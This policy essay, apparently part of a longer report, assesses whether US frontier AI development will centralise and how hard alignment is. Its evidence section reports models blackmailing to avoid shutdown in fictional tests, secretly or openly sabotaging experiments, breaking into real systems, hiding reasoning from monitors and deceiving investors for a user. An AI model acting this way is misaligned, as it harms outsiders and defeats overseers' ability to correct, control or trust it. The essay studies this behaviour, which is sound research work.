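### How the predictions stand

Aschenbrenner predicted in Situational Awareness that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that officials from the Pentagon to Congress would ask whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. As of December 2026, this prediction looks good. Officials have restricted models on security grounds, and politicians of both parties discuss owning part of the industry. The government project he forecast does not exist, but he expected it in 2027 or 2028.

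Hammond expects something looser than a takeover. In *What AI nationalization could really look like*, a Fast Company article from June 2026, he calls contracts, export controls and pressure on companies "the much more likely pathway". Events since then fit his view better than Aschenbrenner's, although that pattern was already visible when he spoke.

The most careful estimate comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which reports a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the United States built one by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model. The average estimate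 was 34 per cent, with an average 90 per cent confidence interval from 11 to 61. The policy experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28.

| Form of government-led project | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Consortium of labs | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised midway | 4% |
| Company compelled by law | 3% |

The workshop's organisers also gave participants a history of 35 American innovations. The government led 78 per cent of the megaprojects and 57 per cent of the dual-use technologies, but only 23 per cent of past advances in AI. A person's forecast therefore depends a good deal on what they think AI resembles. Discussion hardly changed anyone's estimate, which suggests the disagreement is hard to resolve. For comparison, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a government project a 13 per cent chance in 2025.

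The probability of centralisation could be lower or higher than the workshop's figure of 34 per cent. It could be lower because a government-led project could run alongside several private ones, and higher because the figure excludes a merger that came after the first such system. A one-in-three chance is still high enough to justify planning for a well-run government project, though opponents could still influence whether one happens. The workshop report also warns that confident talk of an imminent American project could fulfil itself by leading other countries to start their own.

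### What Washington did in 2026

US policy in 2026 gives some evidence about whether AI development will centralise anyway. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary system for examining models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get it early.

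Trump's executive order increases oversight of several AI firms but does not reduce their number. Ferren and Nguyen note in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* that an earlier draft had a 90-day window, which Trump rejected over fears that it would make American labs less competitive with China. In Ferren's view, the administration has not decided whether to free companies to race, take control of AI for military advantage, or reduce its worst risks. Such an administration could move towards a single project later, but it is not following a plan to create one.

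The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, but the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, according to the newsletter AI Actually. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the department used export controls to make the company withdraw the models and that they returned on 1 July. It calls the result a licensing system in practice.

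This was the strongest intervention of the year, but it fell short of centralisation because Anthropic and its competitors kept their own models. A commenter on Forethought's essay argued that when a central body decides who may train which models and how, that is in effect centralisation, even if several companies do the work. By this looser standard, the June episode was a step towards centralisation, though it concerned release rather than training and lasted less than three weeks.

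The September measures had less substance than their names suggest. On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term and gives the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a new one. The same day, the White House presented an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

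The accord is one page long and sets no penalties or timeline. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The order changes a name, and the accord at most adds light oversight of firms that remain competitors.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's research chief and the government's head of personnel. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. Stan reports that the force has no statutory authority and no budget, so it cannot order companies to merge or do anything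 else. It has a 31 December deadline for external auditors, but auditing is a form of oversight that leaves companies separate. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is meanwhile investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments.

In November, The Wall Street Journal reported a plan to name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, describes a scheme to promote exports, in which the government would bundle American chips and models into packages that foreign buyers could easily choose over Chinese ones. Despite the name, the plan does not centralise development, since it helps more than two dozen firms sell abroad, and it adds little oversight.

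The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills are also before Congress. A bill of this kind would centralise development if it reserved pre-training for one organisation. Reporting duties, audits and licences that apply to every large developer would only increase oversight. A bill that creates a licensing body with wide discretion is harder to classify, because the body could create a single project without any merger by approving only one applicant.

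### Powers to force a merger, and antitrust law

The government already has considerable power over AI companies, but mostly to demand or forbid particular things. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets officials put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization and what it means for AI* (2026) calls this control without equity.

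Early in 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Act. Anthropic had refused to waive its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Ferren describes how the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in February, then kept using its model Claude while it struggled to find a replacement. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that such a dispute makes nationalisation plausible because it is about who decides which military uses are acceptable.

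Under the Act, the government might demand priority access to a model or to computing power. It could not use the Act to nationalise a company or force two to merge. The original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. If Congress authorised a takeover, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners, and leading AI companies are extremely expensive.

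Export controls can stop a company from releasing a model, as Anthropic found, and so cut off its revenue. In theory, a government could do this to every company but one. But the controls do not give the government ownership, and on their own they would not stop a company from training a model for its own use in the United States.

Only new legislation could reliably create a compulsory single project. Congress could charter the project, pay for it, buy out the existing companies and ban everyone else from large-scale pre-training. TBPN Digest calls a ban on private training of frontier models theoretical. The workshop participants doubted that Congress would easily find very large sums for AI.

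Antitrust law is the main obstacle to a voluntary merger of the kind Aschenbrenner imagines. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of all the leading labs would be a clear case. Even if the Justice Department and the FTC decided not to sue, state attorneys general and injured competitors could. The Defense Production Act offers a partial way around this, since it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement approved under the Act. Officials could try to use such an agreement for joint training, but courts might not accept so broad a use.

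Antitrust law makes a quiet deal between companies and officials difficult, but it is legislation, so Congress can exempt a project from it. Antitrust law also does not stop a company from becoming a monopoly by building a better product, which is how a runaway lead would arise.

### The dispute over nationalisation

Public ownership of AI companies became a serious political topic in 2026. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large ones. On 5 June, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked government stakes and warned against nationalisation. OpenAI has proposed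 giving the government 5 per cent of the company, according to *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Patterson and Mallaby).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Futurism reported that he also said nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current path.

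Writing on the news site Zeteo, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for a government takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026). He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs cannot be trusted to hold. He attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, as he reads it, regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He also cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. He says people outside the companies cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to inflate share prices, and he does not trust the owners in either case.

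Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He rejects partial government stakes as well as outright ownership. He argues that officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, so companies would compete for political favour instead of customers, and the United States would lose the private dynamism that put it ahead. His historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines' routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to help reform the board, found that it protected airlines from competition so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers.

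Thierer worries most about speech. He points out that the Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open, and argues that a government that owns part of an AI company could similarly press it to change its models' answers.

Both writers identify real problems, but neither settles the case for a single project. Ackerman's argument is about who owns the companies, and a government could own five labs and keep them separate. His distrust of private owners also gives no reason to trust the officials who would replace them. Thierer's airline example is good evidence about innovation and prices but weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, where people may not be able to try again after a failure. His concern about speech applies even to partial ownership of several companies, so it is the objection that supporters of any public stake most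 need to answer.

Shared ownership might also weaken competition without a merger. If the government held large stakes in every leading lab, it would gain little when one beat another, and it could press them to divide up the work. A 5 per cent stake is probably too small to have this effect.

### Signs that centralisation has begun

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, says nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases and export controls. These are useful signs of growing state power over AI, but all of them could increase while several companies went on training their own models. For centralisation, an assessor should watch who is able to start a new pre-training run. The clearest signs would be these:

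- Leading companies pool their chips and researchers for one pre-training run, and cancel their own.
- One office gains authority to start and stop the largest training runs at several companies, and the government acquires the resulting models. This extends the workshop's definition of a government-led project to the whole industry.
- Congress forbids large-scale pre-training outside one project, or a licensing body refuses every applicant but one.
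- Congress grants an antitrust exemption for joint training, or officials approve an agreement for it under the Defense Production Act. An exemption that covers only the exchange of safety information would not count.
- Congress gives one project enough money to pay for frontier training runs, with no comparable support for its competitors.
- Rivals stop training frontier models and build products on the leader's models instead. This could happen without any government decision, so it would not show up in legislation or budgets.

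The antitrust exemption and the money would probably come first, since a planned merger needs both, and they would give opponents some warning. A company with a runaway lead might give no warning, because it could keep its best models internal for months. As of early December 2026, none of these signs had appeared in public.

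## Whether alignment is easy enough

The second premise of the case for centralisation is that alignment is very likely to be easy or moderately difficult. Money, secrecy and a lead over rivals are useful to a government that can control the AI it builds. But if nobody knows how to control such a system, the first project to build one will lose control of it, whichever country the project belongs to. Martin and colleagues compare a race under those conditions to a suicide race.

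Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the point in terms of international relations in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The first state to reach superintelligence might replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy that it heads. If the AI escaped its makers' control, the AI might head that hierarchy instead. They regard this as a new danger, distinct from the familiar ones of a rival pulling ahead or the race ending in war.

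### The ten levels

Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* sets out a scale that expands on an idea from Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. Each level corresponds to the method that would be enough to align transformative AI. The methods build on one another, so a project at level 6 would still use those from lower levels.

| Level | What would be enough | How it works |
|---|---|---|
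| 1 | Ordinary training | Models take instructions in their common-sense meaning, so developers only have to avoid giving them bad goals. |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's responses in many situations, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | An AI also rates responses, using written principles, to cover cases that people miss. |
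| 4 | Scalable oversight | AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for people to check alone. |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI researchers | AIs that developers have aligned by easier methods help to invent better oversight. |
| 6 | Oversight with interpretability | Researchers examine a model's internal processes, for example with probes that detect signs of deception, and penalise what they find. |
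| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems | Researchers provoke misbehaviour in contained models to learn why it arises. |
| 8 | Theory | Researchers work out in advance how models will generalise, because experiments would be useless or unsafe. |
| 9 | A new kind of AI | Developers abandon deep learning, the basis of today's frontier models. |
| 10 | Nothing | Nobody can align a superintelligent system. |

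The steps between levels are not equal. Martin sees big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. The scale also gives no probabilities, so covering seven of the ten levels does not make the second premise 70 per cent likely.

A method is "enough", in Martin's sense, if it can align a system powerful enough to reduce the overall danger from AI, for example by improving cyberdefence or doing alignment research safely. It does not have to work on every future system. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, has argued that people only need to align an AI capable enough to take over alignment research. The difficulty therefore depends partly on what the AI has to do. A project that wants its AI to hold off every rival probably needs a stronger system than one that wants better software patches, and stronger systems are likely to be harder to align.

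Martin and colleagues treat levels 1–3 as easy. The follow-up to the scale, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, likens failures at these levels to ordinary software faults. A model learns something close to the intended goal, or exploits a loophole without hiding it. One automated research system tried to get around limits on its computing use and to download unapproved software, and its developers noticed. Testing, incident reports and quick fixes can deal with such failures if progress is not too fast. At these levels, a centralised project would need careful engineering but no scientific breakthrough.

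Its competitors would not need one either. Easy alignment also makes CD more workable, because many developers could produce trustworthy systems for defence. Martin and colleagues therefore favour SA at these levels mainly when transformative AI is less than five years away. Martin also notes that the risk of misuse does not depend on how hard alignment was, so misuse makes up a larger share of the total risk when alignment is easy. This equally strengthens worries about proliferation and about misuse by whoever commands a single project.

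At levels 4–7, which Martin and colleagues call moderate, good behaviour in tests no longer shows that a model is safe, because the model may have learned what its raters like instead of the intended goal. At level 6, it may behave well for a long time to pursue some other goal later, and at level 7 it also resists training that would change it. A centralised project would need experimental methods such as scalable oversight and interpretability probes, time to apply them, and officials willing to act on ambiguous evidence. Martin and colleagues think nationalisation would be most useful at levels 5 and 6, because they doubt that regulation could make several competing companies rigorous enough.

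Level 7 is harder than the label "moderate" suggests, because the methods from levels 2 to 6 have failed and researchers must experiment on systems that could cause a catastrophe if they escaped. Someone who accepts the second premise because probes and scalable oversight look promising therefore has reason to accept it only up to level 6.

The strategy fails at levels 8–10. At level 8, a system's abilities at some point jump so suddenly that lessons from weaker models stop applying. Researchers might spend years removing deception from smaller models, see steady progress, and then have only one attempt at aligning the system that makes the jump. A project in this position needs to be able to stop and to persuade its rivals to stop too. If transformative AI is still decades away, Martin and colleagues would continue with CD even here, hoping that a safer kind of AI turns up.

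### How sure a government has to be

Nobody knows how hard alignment is. The critic who objected to Martin and colleagues' analysis argues that humanity could lose everything if AI is misaligned, whereas a moratorium mostly causes delay. The critic therefore prefers a moratorium to SA unless we can be extremely confident that alignment is easy, but makes an exception for a moratorium that has a reasonable chance of preventing good AI for ever.

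Martin and colleagues replied that SA can also make sense when alignment is moderately difficult, provided that this level of difficulty is highly probable. They also denied that a moratorium can do only limited harm. If a careful developer slows down and loses its lead, somebody else might build a catastrophically misaligned system that the careful developer could have defended against, and that loss would be as large as any that SA could cause. They called a half-successful moratorium the worst of all worlds. But they conceded that uncertainty favours a moratorium more than their comparison does, especially for someone who gives real weight to the possibility that alignment is hard or that advanced AI arrives early.

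This was a large concession, because a government has to choose between SA and a moratorium before it knows how hard alignment is.

The reply about failed moratoriums has two weaknesses. It compares how bad two disasters would be but ignores how likely each one is. It also works only if alignment is feasible, as Martin and colleagues say. At levels 8–10, racing would have caused a catastrophe anyway, so little is lost if a moratorium fails. A moratorium gives up the careful developer's lead, but that lead is valuable only if the developer could have used it to align its AI. So the reply mainly persuades people who already believe the second premise.

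The critic's demand for extreme confidence goes too far in the other direction, because it compares SA with a moratorium that works, while a government can only choose to attempt one. When a worldwide halt is very unlikely, attempting one does little to prevent disaster if alignment is hard, and may do harm if alignment is easier. The confidence SA requires therefore depends on how achievable a moratorium is, and no single threshold applies to everyone.

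Uncertainty about how hard alignment is also gives governments a reason to prefer plans they can change. Martin and colleagues suggest that CD may be the prudent default when the level of difficulty is unknown, because it leaves both other strategies open. A government that starts with SA and later finds alignment hard will have to ask for cooperation from rivals it has spent years trying to beat.

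### What frontier models have done

Some of the best evidence for the easier levels comes from attempts to train bad behaviour away. In 2025, Anthropic found that AI models in fictional scenarios sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well, with far less data.

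That last result is encouraging. Advising a user is quite unlike the test, so the model seems to have learned something general. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios resembling a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. If a developer trains a model this way, the model will look aligned even if it would still misbehave elsewhere, and the test will no longer detect the problem.

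*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six developers. Each model played a research agent at an AI company, working on a fictional project that included an experiment the agent had objected to. Each model had 20 runs, and another AI classified the results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so in one, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. Ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team, in 5 to 13 runs each.

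These figures show that such behaviour exists, but they are a poor guide to its frequency. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures, and they refined this one against only some of the models, including Gemini. In 12 runs, Gemini's output also included a remark that it might be in a test. This could mean that the scenario exaggerates Gemini's misbehaviour. The scenario could also understate it, since Claude misbehaved more in Anthropic's 2025 study when its output stated that the situation was real.

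Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use when it published that study. By 2026 there were real cases. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer to make him change his mind after he rejected its code. More seriously, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

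In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers reran the episode from several points, with stronger hints that the environment was real, and Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it would take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

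Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task. However, its pre-release audits did not detect a problem this serious. In July it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because it relied too much on the models' statements about their own beliefs.

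A separate case involved no misconfiguration. The UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were switched off in all these tests. The results are therefore a good indication of how the model behaves when only its training restrains it, which is the question here, though a poor estimate of what customers experience.

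Anthropic's own ratings have moved in the same direction. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low in a pilot assessment of its 2025 models, and again in the document it published with Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). In August it raised the rating to "low", citing the cyber incidents, and had no plans to release a stronger internal system known as Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

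In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports the August rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that an unknown flaw that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. Anthropic thinks its other precautions are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a flaw exists, so the rating depends heavily on there being none. One limit Anthropic lists is that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, which is the kind of change that separates level 8 from the levels below it.

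METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a different part of the assessment, about AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Faster research can help or hinder alignment, because Level 5 depends on AI that can do useful safety research, but the same AI can shorten the time before the next, more dangerous model.

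The most pessimistic evidence comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some said that the most advanced models conceal part of their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Insiders disagree about whether the problem can be fixed, and some want the companies to stop training new models.

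It is impossible to tell from anonymous accounts what share of the staff holds these views, and some of the fear about releasing models may be about misuse by customers. The reports about control are harder to attribute to worries about misuse, and they come from people close to models that outsiders cannot examine. OpenAI responded that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which bears directly on centralisation because a secret government project would keep all its models internal.

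This evidence makes the easiest levels look less likely than they did a few years ago. When *How difficult is AI Alignment?* appeared, shortly after OpenAI published its safety tests of o1 in September 2024, nobody had seen level 4 failures outside deliberate demonstrations. Most of the 2026 incidents resemble levels 1–3, because the models pursued their assigned tasks recklessly but without much concealment, and better training has since reduced the problem. But Mythos 5's biased reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and if the accounts given to Mills are accurate, some unreleased models already need the methods of level 4 or above. The evidence is much less useful for distinguishing level 5 from level 9, because even at the hardest levels, today's models could look as manageable as they do now, with serious problems starting only in a later model.

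### Whose intentions

An intent-aligned model serves whoever gives it orders, even when the orders are bad. In a small example from Lynch and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acted as an assistant to a fictional company founder who was closing his business. At his request, it sent 11 investors a misleading figure for the money they would share, drafted a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to him, and removed that payment from the records. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment.

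The model did well by the standard of intent alignment until it refused. In another run it disobeyed the founder by warning the investors, which was better for them but a failure of intent alignment. The models that openly blocked the research experiment showed the same independence. A military commander would probably call this independence a defect, and a government that controlled the training could try to remove it.

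Anthropic's progress is only partial evidence that a government project could align its AI. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results by teaching Claude to reason about ethics and by training it on documents about the character it should have. Officials who wanted an AI that simply obeyed might not use those methods, and nobody has shown that training for obedience alone would generalise as well.

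They would also have to decide whom the AI obeys when a president, an agency head and the person at the keyboard want different things. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons was already a disagreement of this sort. The choice matters more if alignment is easy, because a small group with access to the model could then use standard training to make it loyal to themselves, without many researchers helping or knowing.

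### What to measure before committing

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, wants a government project to keep estimating how hard alignment is and whether it is on course to solve the problem in time. She counts persistent trouble with deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, as evidence that alignment is hard. Methods that keep reducing these problems as models grow are evidence that it is easier. A government could start collecting this evidence from existing companies before it merges anything:

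| What to measure | Result that counts against proceeding |
|---|---|
| Rates of serious misbehaviour in successive models that developers have trained with the same safety methods | The rate rises with capability, or old problems return in new forms |
| Behaviour on tests that developers have never seen | Models do much worse than on familiar tests |
| Whether auditors can find flaws that another team has planted in a model | They often miss them |
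| Whether audits before release predict later incidents | Serious incidents come as a surprise |
| Whether behaviour changes when a model has reason to think nobody is testing it | It gets worse |
| Confidential estimates from all staff who work on the strongest models | Many doubt that they can control the next one |

These tests need many more runs than most published studies have used. A model that behaves well in 20 out of 20 runs could still misbehave up to about 16 per cent of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need roughly 3,000 runs in realistic conditions without a failure. Even at that rate, a project that gave its AI a million such tasks a day could expect up to a thousand failures daily.

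They also need independent testers with full access. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but a government about to stake its security on the answer could insist on access to the models and training records, and on private interviews with staff.

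Good results would support the second premise only up to about level 6. No test on current models can rule out level 8, because the danger there begins with a change that weaker models do not show. A government would need some other reason to rule it out, such as a theory of how models generalise that had correctly predicted the behaviour of several new generations of models. Without such a reason, it should still assign a substantial probability to the hardest levels, even if every measurement looks good.

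Anthropic's audits did not predict the cyber incidents, which gives the public record as of December 2026 at least one clear result against proceeding. Mills's sources suggest that a staff survey might produce another. Harmful behaviour fell from Mythos 5 to its successors, which favours proceeding, but the developer ran that comparison itself, and in a simulation.

A government should also decide in advance which results would stop the project, because a race gives it a strong incentive to explain bad ones away. Some American officials may already believe that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", a view that the Center for a New American Security quotes (CNAS, 2026). Officials who start with that belief are unlikely to halt a project because its models did badly in a test.

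## Whether the project can win and still have time for safety

Even officials who are willing to halt a project need time to do it, and the third premise, that the project can expect to win the race, does not guarantee that they will have it. If the project finishes a week ahead of its rival but its AI still needs six months of safety work, it must either use a system it does not trust or let the rival overtake it. Its lead therefore has to last at least as long as the safety work that remains once its AI becomes dangerous. How long that work takes depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

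### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between speed and safety as a game. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

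Suppose a rival with a capability of 0.7 drops every precaution, so that it scores 0.7. A leader at 0.9 must keep its safety level, s, below 0.2 to win, which leaves more than an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A leader at 1.3 can raise s to almost 0.6 and still win, which makes it about three times as likely to end up with a safe AI.

Whether the rival would drop every precaution depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. A team gets a value of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so a trailing team has nothing to lose by dropping its precautions.

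At an enmity of 0.5, the leader at 0.9 can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.5. To beat that score, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so trying to win is worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win gives the rival a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is worth 0.2 overall, so the rival has no reason to cut its safety that far. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

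The model then draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the risk falls. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
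| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. Less obviously, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. Extra teams can make the race safer, however, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team that took risks is then less likely to win.

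Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. This supports centralisation, but merging the American companies would leave a Chinese rival in the race, and that rival would probably be more hostile to the merged project than the companies were to each other. In the table, going from five teams at an enmity of 0.5 to two teams at an enmity of 1 leaves the risk at 67 per cent if every team's capability is public. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk falls only from 60 to 50 per cent.

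The model is very simple, since each team chooses once and cannot improve its capability or slow down halfway. Still, its account of a trailing team fits some evidence from people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a two-player game chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option, although they had far less at stake than a government would.

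### Competition between Western companies

Each American company's closest rivals are currently other American companies. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year from March 2023. The next-longest lead since then was a little over three months. A company that paused for half a year of safety work would therefore expect a domestic competitor to overtake it well before a Chinese developer caught up. A single project would have no domestic competitor, so it could use the country's whole lead over China for safety work. This is the third premise's best argument for a merger.

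The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much such competition might matter. He models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Holding all three to the same limit on the share of computing power they spend on capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4 per cent. Requiring each lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without slowing the race, lowers the chance only to 54 per cent.

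The labs race because each gains commercially from arriving first and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In Gan's baseline, removing the commercial contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common limit. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If labs racing at full speed have a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap. The model helps explain how racing causes harm, but it cannot be used to estimate how much harm the real race causes.

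Gan gets this result without merging the labs. In his model, three labs that obey the same limit on speed develop at the pace that is best for them as a group. A lab that adopts the limit alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the labs.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked companies in democracies to agree on common limits to the pace of progress, and said that some forms of coordination would need government support. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that such limits would help but that companies could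 game them. A merger is better than a common limit to the extent that companies would evade the limit, or that antitrust law would prevent them from agreeing on one.

Competition can also make AI safer. Hadshar and Davidson point out that rival companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Merging the companies into one project would remove those incentives, and teams inside the project might keep racing each other.

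Amodei calls this dynamic a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few of these conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic benefits from this story, but the mechanism is plausible.

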